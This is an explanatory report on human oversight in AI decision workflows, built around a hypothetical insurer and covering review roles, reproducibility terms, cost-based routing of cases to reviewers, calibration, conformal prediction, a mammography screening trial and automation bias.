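# Human oversight, edge cases and reproducibility in AI workflows

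## The parts of an AI workflow and where people enter it

An AI workflow is the sequence of steps from incoming data, through a model and a decision rule, to an action, the record of that action and the retraining of the model. Banks, hospitals and welfare offices that run such workflows usually have people at some step to approve, correct or stop the output. This work is commonly called human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. These workflows also raise the more technical question of whether anyone can get the same result from them twice.

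### One claim, from intake to retraining

A hypothetical insurer handles 10,000 household claims a day. A policyholder who lives near the Danish border uploads a claim form, two photographs of a flooded kitchen and a repair invoice for 17,200 Danish kroner, about €2,300. This stage is intake, and people shaped it months earlier, when managers decided to keep all claims involving an injury out of the automated path.

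In the next step, data preparation, software reads the documents and fills in a row of fields, such as policy number, date, cause and amount. A clerk can correct a field by hand, though at this volume clerks see few of them. The model then turns the row into a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the policy covers the claim. Nobody looks at individual scores as they appear. An analyst can watch summary figures, such as the average score per day, and investigate when they change.

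A decision rule converts the score into an action. The invented insurer pays a claim automatically if the score is at least 0.95 and the amount is at most €5,000. Every other claim goes to a reviewer, a person who checks, approves or overrides an output. Passing a case to a person is called escalation. Only a reviewer can refuse a claim. On an ordinary day the rule settles 9,000 of the 10,000 claims, so its coverage, the share of cases that the system decides without a person, is 90%. Automatic payments go out in a batch at six the next morning, and a supervisor can hold any of them before then.

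Every step leaves an entry in the record. Each week an auditor draws 200 automatically paid claims from it, out of about 63,000, and no person looks at the rest. EDPS warns about sampling because the review comes after the decision has taken effect and can miss errors outside the sample, especially where a system does worse for some groups than for others. A policyholder who disputes a refusal can appeal to a handler who had no part in it, but she can argue her case only if she knows why her claim was refused, so EDPS calls for explanations that let the affected person challenge the decision. Once a quarter the insurer retrains the model on closed claims, including reviewers' corrections. A person decides which records go in and whether the new version replaces the old one.

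### In the loop, on the loop, in command

In everyday use, "human in the loop" covers too many roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to several lineages that have since merged: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. A reviewer at the invented insurer may do all three in one morning, by stopping a wrong payment, signing a refusal and producing a label for next quarter's model.

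Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect without her, she is in the loop and works as a gate. If the workflow delivers its output anyway, and she can prevent, change or override it, she is on the loop and works as a switch. The insurer's refusals have a gate and its overnight payments have a switch. Both might appear on screen as a list of claims with a button beside each, but if nobody is there to press the buttons, refusals stop and payments continue. Baum and Laux point out that an influential scale of automation puts approval and veto on neighbouring steps, as if they differed only in degree.

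Control from on the loop also differs in when it happens. The supervisor who holds a payment overnight acts before it takes effect, and Baum and Laux count that as synchronous despite the delay. The weekly audit is asynchronous because it comes too late to change the decision under review, though it can change how the workflow treats future claims. The manager who set the €5,000 limit exercised what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control, if she can revise the limit as results come in. If nobody can revise it, they regard it as ordinary design. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month field study, applies the same distinction and predicts that asynchronous review will become more common because it scales better as systems do more on their own.

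One person can hold several of these positions, which is convenient but a little risky. A reviewer who signs refusals and also monitors the refusal process is checking her own work. Baum and Laux's main remedy is an independent review of the overall patterns. They also deny that a gate amounts to oversight. A reviewer who approves everything, perhaps out of automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what it fails to flag), is not overseeing anything, even though she is in the loop.

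European policy documents define these terms differently. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the 2019 definitions of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, in which "in the loop" means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle. Under Baum and Laux's test, someone who is merely able to intervene is on the loop, so the two sources classify the supervisor with her overnight batch differently. The stricter sense is more useful, and this report uses it from here on. A person is in the loop only if they must act before an output takes effect.

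The gate-and-switch picture leaves out the expert group's third term, human in command, which includes the power to decide whether to use the system at all. The invented insurer's board would use that power if it took the model out of service for the month after a major flood, when claims look nothing like the training data. The European Commission lists human in command beside the other two terms as a way to achieve oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act includes a narrower version, which lets the overseer of a high-risk system decide not to use it in a particular situation.

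### Five roles for the user of an agent

A person reviews a single score at most once, while an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps, can involve its user many times in one task or never. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left for the user. It defines autonomy as how far the designers let an agent run without its user's involvement, and treats this as a choice separate from capability. To illustrate this, it describes how one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, would handle the same research request at five levels of autonomy.

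Suppose the invented insurer gives its reviewers an agent that can open policy files, look up repair prices and write to tradespeople. The reviewer on the flooded-kitchen claim could then be any of the following:

- **Operator.** She plans and runs the investigation, and the agent helps on request, say by summarising the policy.
- **Collaborator.** She and the agent divide the work. She can edit the agent's part or take it over at any time.
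- **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the investigation and asks for her knowledge and preferences. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no means of taking control directly.
- **Approver.** The agent comes to her only when it cannot get further alone: it lacks a password, it has reached a dead end, or the next action requires her signature.
- **Observer.** She can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. She has no other control.

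The last two may be closer than they look. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep a disengaged approver from rubber-stamping, and they note that an agent that needs only one simple approval to produce a risky result is about as risky as one that never asks. Before it can seek approval, the agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about, and the approver has little control over the rest. For example, if the agent doesn't consider an email to the plumber consequential, it sends the email without asking.

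Their definition of "user" covers whoever issues the request, human or AI, so an agent with an approver may have no person involved.

### Edge case, error and failure

Nobody had tested the invented insurer's document reader on an invoice in kroner, so the kitchen claim is an edge case, meaning an input or situation that the system's data, rules or tests did not adequately cover. The reader ignored the currency and entered €17,200 in the amount field. This is an error, meaning a wrong output at one step. A failure is when the workflow as a whole does something it should not, or does not do something it should. Sending the policyholder €17,200 would be a failure.

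The model gave the claim 0.96, enough for automatic payment, but the rule escalated it because the amount was over €5,000. The reviewer opened the invoice, noticed the currency and entered €2,300. The limit was meant to keep large claims from being paid automatically, and it caught the currency error only by chance. With an invoice for 4,000 kroner (about €540), the reader would have entered €4,000, the rule would have approved automatic payment, and the same edge case would have caused a failure that no person saw.

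Edge cases, errors and failures can also occur separately. If the reader had stopped at the unfamiliar currency and asked for help, there would have been an edge case but no error. The model can misjudge an ordinary claim, which is an error without an edge case. A bank outage that delays payments is a failure even if every output was right.

EDPS warns against assuming that systems will pass unusual cases to a person, because even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no mechanism for doing so. In its example, a benefits system should alert a person when income records conflict with the income an applicant declared. The kroner invoice is a harder case because its score showed no uncertainty to act on. EDPS also cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot did not detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky.

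### Getting the same result twice

Four words need fixing before anyone can say whether a workflow gives the same result again.

- **Repeatability:** the same team running the same system under the same conditions gets the same result, within a stated tolerance. The insurer's own analysts rerun Tuesday's claims.
- **Reproducibility:** another team using the same data, code and records gets the same result, within a stated tolerance. An outside auditor does the rerun.
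- **Replicability:** a new study with new data or an independently built system reaches the same conclusion. A second insurer builds its own model and also finds that it can safely settle nine claims in ten.
- **Determinism:** identical inputs always give bit-for-bit identical outputs.

Determinism is the strictest of these, but it doesn't ensure that the output is correct. The insurer's document reader, for example, could change kroner to euros on every run. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) reports determinism and correctness separately because a run can be deterministic but wrong, or correct but impossible to reproduce.

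An organisation also has to state whether its tolerance for differences between runs applies to scores or to decisions, because a small change in score can change the decision. Suppose the insurer accepts differences of up to 0.001 between two runs of its model. A claim that scores 0.9501 on Tuesday and 0.9499 on Wednesday is within that tolerance, but under its rule the insurer would pay the claim on Tuesday and send it to a reviewer on Wednesday.

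Other people use these words differently. Barba (2018) catalogued usage across many fields and found that some make no distinction between "reproduce" and "replicate", while others give them opposite meanings. In metrology, the science of measurement, the standard reference is the International Vocabulary of Metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Its *repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period of time. Its reproducibility condition allows different locations, operators and measuring systems. This is far looser than an auditor rerunning someone else's code. JCGM adds that a specification should say, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

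The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing society that awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, adopted the first and last of these ideas. Because software is easier to share than a laboratory instrument, it added a new one between them, a rerun with the original authors' materials, which it called "replication". In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM announced that it had swapped "reproduced" and "replicated" to match the rest of science, after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 carry the old meanings. The archived page for those badges, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), can mislead readers because its list of definitions now puts the new wording beside the old labels. Only the badge descriptions further down keep the earlier meanings.

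*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) uses "reproducibility" when a study reuses the original data and code, and "replicability" when it collects new data.

| Usage | Same team, same setup | Another team, original materials | Independent system or new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCGM | repeatability | no separate word | reproducibility |
| ACM, until May 2020 | repeatability | replicability | reproducibility |
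| ACM, since May 2020 | repeatability | reproducibility | replicability |
| National Academies | reproducibility (the definition names no team) | reproducibility | replicability |

This report follows the usage in the third row. Even the bodies that agree on the terms differ in how closely they expect results to match. The National Academies expect reproduced results to agree nearly bitwise in many cases, whereas ACM's badge rules require agreement only within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment.

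Some modern cases fit none of these definitions. If the invented insurer rents its document reader from a provider, and the provider changes the underlying model in April, a rerun in May uses a different system, but not one built independently. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) reports this problem in repeating published studies that relied on commercial language models, and concludes that such a repeat meets neither ACM definition. Freezing the model alone does not help much either. *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning* (2025) describes reproducibility as a property of the whole pipeline, which for the kitchen claim includes the document reader, the exchange rate and the €5,000 limit.

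### Why a correction needs a record

In June the policyholder appeals. She says the reviewer's €2,300 left out the second page of the invoice. The appeals handler has to judge a correction that someone else made three months ago. Rerunning the claim won't show why a person handled it if the engineers have since updated the reader to recognise kroner. The rerun will show the right currency, a modest amount and an automatic payment. To assess what the reviewer did, the handler needs the claim as it stood in March: the scanned pages, the €17,200, the score, the rule in force that day and whatever the reviewer had on her screen. For steps that can't be reproduced even in principle, the summary of the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* recommends keeping the intermediate results and outputs.

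Reproducibility needs oversight just as much. An auditor who reran the March workflow would have got €17,200 again, and the match would have looked reassuring. It took a person with the invoice to see that the number was wrong. The record has to include her reason for the correction as well as the new amount, because the claim will also be used in the next round of retraining. Without the reason, the policyholder would appear to have asked for more than seven times her loss.

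## Deciding which cases go to a person

An organisation that routes by confidence lets the system decide the cases it is most likely to get right and gives the rest to people. The invented insurer, for example, pays a claim automatically only if the model's score is at least 0.95. Its managers may have chosen that cut-off because it looked prudent, but they could have calculated it from what mistakes and reviews cost. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published a way to set the cut-off for pattern-recognition machines that could decline to classify an input.

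### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs the insurer €200 and a review costs €10. The only automatic decision is to pay the claim, so the score (the probability that the policy covers the claim) is also the probability p that the decision is right. Paying without review therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × €200.

A review costs €10 plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. If she errs in 2% of cases and each error costs €200, the total is 10 + 0.02 × 200, or €14. Paying a claim automatically has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 200, where p is the claim's score, so review is cheaper when p is below 0.93. At a score of 0.90, automatic payment costs an expected €20, which is more than the €14 review. At 0.96 it costs €8, which is less.

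Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimal rule and how errors fall as rejections rise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule in its usual modern form: if an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, reject whenever no answer has a probability above 1 − c. For the insurer, c is 14/200, or 0.07.

A less accurate reviewer should see fewer claims. If she never errs, the cut-off is 1 − 10/200 = 0.95, which is also the insurer's actual rule. If she errs in 10% of cases, a review costs €30 in all and the cut-off falls to 0.85. For claims between 0.85 and 0.93, the €30 review would then cost more than the model's mistakes.

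The €200 is also an average over very different claims. With the 2% reviewer, the cut-off rises to 0.975 if a wrong payment would cost €2,000 and drops to 0.78 if it would cost €50. A single cut-off therefore sends too many small claims to people and too few large ones. The insurer's €5,000 limit is a crude correction for this.

### Whether 0.93 means 93%

Chow's rule requires true probabilities, which a model's scores may not be. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. To check it, an analyst groups closed claims by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its claims that were payable. Suppose 1,000 claims had scores around 0.94, but only 880 were payable. With a cut-off of 0.93, the insurer would pay all of them automatically at an actual average cost of €24 each, although reviewing them would have cost €14 each. *Multiple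 Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Two common measures summarise such a check, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error is the average gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, scored as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

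Confidence scores with a low calibration error can still be useless for routing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard counterexample, a model that attaches the same confidence to every answer. If the insurer's model scored every claim 0.90, and 90% of claims were payable, its calibration error would be zero. A cut-off of 0.93 would send all 10,000 claims to reviewers, and a cut-off of 0.85 would send none.

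The model in this example lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Poor calibration is easier to fix. If claims scored 0.94 have been right 88% of the time, the analyst can relabel that score as 0.88, provided the future resembles the past. Relabelling doesn't change the order of the claims, so it can't fix poor ranking.

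### Error against coverage

An analyst can show the trade-off between coverage and errors on one curve. She ranks a batch of closed claims by score, lowers the cut-off from the top, and at each point plots coverage, the share of claims the system would decide, against the error rate among those claims. If the scores discriminate well, errors stay rare until coverage is high. The insurer can set a maximum error rate and choose the highest coverage that meets it, or set the coverage it needs and accept the resulting error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best strategy for each of these problems, and neither requires the insurer to put a price on a review.

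A system that is mediocre at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones has to discard many valid answers to reach a low error rate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a system that is wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71. To get its error rate down to 5%, the system has to discard 52% of its valid answers, and it then answers about 38% of questions. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still discards about 28% of its valid answers.

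The curve is also an average. Suppose 400 of the 9,000 claims that the invented insurer pays each day come with foreign invoices, and 15% of those payments are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the other 8,600. That makes 60 wrong payments in the small group and 43 in the large one, for an overall error rate of 1.1%, which looks fine. All 60 scored above 0.95, so no reviewer saw them. The weekly audit of 200 paid claims would contain about nine with foreign invoices and one or two of the errors, too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

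Raising the cut-off may not help. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain on low-confidence cases can widen the gap between groups even as average accuracy improves. This happens when the model is confidently wrong about one group, because a stricter cut-off removes the other groups' errors but leaves that group's in place. The paper also found that abstention can work well on models that are equally accurate across groups without a cut-off. The insurer therefore needs a curve for each group it can identify, and a random sample of high-scoring claims from each.

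### Learning to defer

Chow's rule as applied above assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every claim. Learning to defer drops that assumption. It trains a router, either a separate model or an extra output of the original one, to predict where the person will do better than the model.

The router is trained on past claims for which the file includes the model's answer, a reviewer's answer and the correct answer, established independently of both. It learns to estimate how likely the model and the reviewer each are to be right about a new claim. With the same costs as before, review is worth its cost when the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than 10/200, or 5 percentage points.

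Under this rule, a claim for a burst pipe with clear photographs goes to the reviewer, because she has a 99.5% chance of being right and the model has 94%, a gap of 5.5 points. A fixed cut-off of 0.93 would have paid it automatically. A claim for storm damage to an old roof stays with the model, because the reviewer's chance is 90% against the model's 88%, and that slight advantage isn't worth €10. The fixed cut-off would have escalated it. Training the model and the router together can also let the model give up some accuracy on cases that people handle well and gain it elsewhere.

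The hard part is getting the right data. The insurer has reviewers' answers mainly for claims that its current rule escalated, and the router can learn little from them about how reviewers would do on the rest. To find out, the insurer would have to send reviewers a random sample of ordinary claims and pay for reviews that mostly don't change the decision. The router's estimates also depend on the habits of particular reviewers, so they become outdated if half the team leaves.

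### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. A workflow can act automatically when the set has one member and send the case to a person when it has more. Suppose the invented insurer has a model that assigns each claim a cause of damage (flood, burst pipe or leaking roof) and wants the set to contain the right cause 95% of the time.

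1. The analyst sets aside 999 closed claims that the model did not train on and whose true cause she knows.
2. For each one she computes a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause.
3. She sorts the misfit scores from smallest to largest and takes the 950th. Say it is 0.75.
4. For a new claim, the set includes every cause with a misfit of at most 0.75, meaning a probability of at least 0.25.

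If the model scores a claim 0.62 for flood, 0.30 for burst pipe and 0.08 for roof, the set contains flood and burst pipe, and a reviewer has to choose between them.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new claim is exchangeable with the 999 old ones, meaning that shuffling all 1,000 would not change their joint probabilities, then its misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, and whenever it is, the set contains the true cause. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated, although a poor model produces large sets.

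This is called a coverage guarantee. Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of cases decided without a person. With a 95% guarantee, about 50 of every 1,000 sets will omit the true cause. If 600 of 1,000 claims have a one-member set, all 50 errors could be among those 600, and 8.3% of the automatic decisions would then be wrong. The insurer therefore has to measure the error rate of its one-member sets separately.

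Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for an insurer. If the 999 claims date from a dry summer and a river then floods, the new claims differ systematically from the old ones and the guarantee no longer holds. The procedure doesn't detect such a change, so the insurer needs a separate method that recognizes unfamiliar inputs. Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all claims, so it can fail for foreign invoices and be exceeded for the rest. Running the procedure separately for each group solves this if each group has enough closed claims.

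### How sure is a language model?

If the insurer used a language model to read claims, it could ask the model to state its confidence. Several 2026 studies tested whether stated confidence tracks accuracy.

The probabilities that models give for their own success are often badly off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and asked for the probability that it would resolve each. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a forecaster who said 10% every time would have scored about 0.09 (lower is better). The model was better at ranking the conjectures by how likely it was to resolve them, with an AUROC of 0.714. Khaitan and colleagues describe their results as exploratory, and open research problems are very different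 from everyday cases such as kitchen floods.

Choosing a more accurate model doesn't reliably make stated confidence a better guide to which cases should go to a person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline.

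It also matters when the model is asked for its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after solving a problem. In mathematics, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.500, no better than chance, before answering to 0.791 afterwards. The gains for factual recall were modest. An insurer that tries to save money by routing claims before the model has read them properly would be relying on the weaker signal.

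Another approach is to check how consistently the model gives the same answer, ignoring its stated confidence. The insurer asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and groups the answers by meaning. If nine answers give a burst pipe as the cause and one gives a flood, the answers are fairly consistent. If they split five, three and two, the claim should go to a person. *Semantic entropy* measures the split as −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is 0.33 for the first split and 1.03 for the second.

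Disagreement among a model's repeated answers seems to be a better signal than its stated confidence, but it is far from perfect. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that, averaged over five models, semantic uncertainty and the probabilities of the model's own words both separated right from wrong answers better than confidence expressed in language on every dataset. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* puts most published AUROC values for realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85, whatever the method, and cites an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task. Disagreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If a document reader always takes kroner for euros, ten runs will give the same wrong answer and cost ten times as much as one.

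Organisations with enough labelled answers can also train a component to predict whether the model is right. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for one such component, a "confidence score head". Overall, 81% of the model's answers were right. Accepting only answers that the head scored at 0.5 or more raised this to 95%. This threshold accepted about 65% of all answers and 76% of the right ones. That makes the head a useful filter, but most of the evidence comes from one dataset of reading-comprehension questions. Results were weaker for reasoning models in high-stakes domains. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the best estimators using the model's internal states reached an AUROC of only about 0.65, and that methods which ranked answers well tended not to be the best calibrated.

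An AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 is enough to decide which answers a reviewer should look at first, but it's a weak justification for accepting the others without review, at least where the model is often wrong.

### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in European programmes, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which examinations needed the second reader. It included more than 100,000 women in the Swedish national screening programme.

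*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, after first reading the images without them. The system flagged roughly the highest-scoring 1% of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The 342 examinations that the software failed to score got standard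 reading.

The manufacturer had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. In this population only 7.2% scored 10, so a cut-off chosen elsewhere may send more or fewer cases to people than expected.

The primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to collect. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, January 2026) reports the rate.

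| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

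Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives.

The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it did, but it did not establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces 12% fewer interval cancers, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls the reduction clinically relevant, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI group also had fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers, though Gommers and colleagues present those comparisons as descriptive only.

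If the programme went further and left the lowest scores unread, it would probably miss few of the cancers that radiologists now find. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that 208 of the 244 cancers detected in the AI group were among the 2,875 examinations that scored 10. Radiologists found six among the 30,464 that scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. These figures count only detected cancers, however. The paper also cites retrospective studies of the same software in which just 45% of interval cancers, those that screening missed, had scored 10. More than half therefore had scores that MASAI assigned to one reader, though many of these cancers may not have been visible on the images.

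So MASAI is good evidence for using a score to allocate a second reader, but offers little evidence about workflows like the invented insurer's, where nine cases in ten have no reader. It also tested the routing and the marks together, so how much each contributed to the extra detection is unknown. Other designs gave different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection was about the same (a ratio of 1.04), and with a Korean study in which AI support for a single reader raised detection by 13.8%. It advises against using its own pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions. MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists in one region.

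### Seventeen reviewers

The cut-off also determines the reviewers' workload. If the invented insurer escalates 10% of its 10,000 daily claims and each review takes six minutes, that is 1,000 reviews and 100 hours of work a day. A reviewer who works six productive hours a day can review 60 claims, so the insurer needs 17 reviewers at work each day, before allowing for holidays and illness. If coverage falls from 90% to 85%, it needs 25 reviewers a day.

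Chow's rule assumes the insurer can buy as many reviews as are worth their price. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers the case where reviewers can only process a limited number of cases. The insurer's 12 reviewers can handle 720 claims a day. Claims over €5,000 and possible refusals must go to a person whatever their score. If there are 300 of those, the reviewers can also take the 420 lowest-scoring claims among the rest, so the cut-off changes with the day's volume. Calibration matters less here, since the insurer only needs to know which claims are the most doubtful.

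Shortening the reviews could cost more than it saves. At three minutes each, nine reviewers could do the work of 17, and the cost per review would fall from €10 to €5, saving €5,000 a day. But if rushing raised their error rate from 2% to 10%, they would make 100 mistakes a day instead of 20, and at €200 each the extra 80 would cost €16,000.

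## How well reviewers catch a model's errors

Reviewers can lower a model's error rate by correcting its wrong outputs, but they can also raise it by overriding correct ones. Suppose the invented insurer's model is wrong on 1% of a day's 10,000 claims, and reviewers check them all. If they correct 30% of the 100 errors, 70 remain. If they also wrongly override 2% of the 9,900 correct outputs, they add 198 errors. The total is then 268 wrong decisions, so review has raised the error rate from 1% to about 2.7%.

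### The break-even point

Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. The error rate after review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. Review lowers the error rate only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, or equivalently, if e exceeds f/(c + f).

The insurer's reviewers catch 30% of the model's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs, so they add more errors than they remove if the model is wrong less than 6.25% of the time (0.02/0.32). Catching 80% of errors would lower this break-even point to 2.4%. Cutting wrong overrides to 0.2% would lower it to 0.7%, so with a good model, avoiding wrong overrides can matter more than catching more errors.

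The condition also supports sending reviewers the doubtful cases. When the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, the same reviewers fix 30 errors and introduce 18 new ones.

Some errors cost more than others. If each wrong payment costs €2,000 and each wrong override causes a delay that costs €50, the reviewers who check all 10,000 claims save €60,000 in wrong payments and lose €9,900 to delays, even though they add errors overall. But at €10 a review, checking every claim costs €100,000.

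### Which errors people miss

How often reviewers catch an error depends heavily on the kind of error. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted. The researchers had actually written the figures to control the errors. Workers corrected 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the reporting rules to spot the error, they corrected only 31%, although the rules were on every screen. One figure was correct, but recognising that required knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly.

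If the same pattern holds, the insurer's reviewers might notice most mistyped amounts but miss most payments that break a policy exclusion, even though catching those payments is probably the main reason to employ them.

Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, so scepticism raises both c and f in the formula. The sceptical workers were more accurate overall, but four of the seven figures that counted in this experiment were wrong. Scepticism might not improve accuracy with a model that errs on 1% of claims.

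### Following bad advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines commission errors as following wrong advice despite contrary information, and omission errors as failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A reviewer at the insurer makes a commission error if she refuses a claim on the model's suggestion although the photographs support the policyholder. She makes an omission error if the document reader drops the second page of an invoice and she doesn't look for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have found both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring work, and the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability.

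Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen before forming one's own view, probably contributes to commission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct; 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. Correct suggestions presumably helped, so these drops overstate how much wrong suggestions hurt accuracy compared with reading unaided.

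Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

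Both groups had the chatbot, so this trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below it.

The evidence against automation bias comes mostly from experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers, who often rush and have no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all used experts on realistic tasks, and when studies of that kind did find a bias, the evidence was much weaker.

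*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. It therefore seems unlikely that the doctors copied the chatbot's output wholesale, though the result doesn't show how they would respond to a wrong recommendation. Expertise probably helps reviewers catch errors, but the radiologists' results make it hard to rely on.

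### When errors are rare

Errors are much rarer in most working systems than in these experiments. If the insurer's model is wrong on 1% of claims, a reviewer who checks 60 claims a day comes across one roughly every other day. After a hundred correct outputs in a row, she may well stop looking closely.

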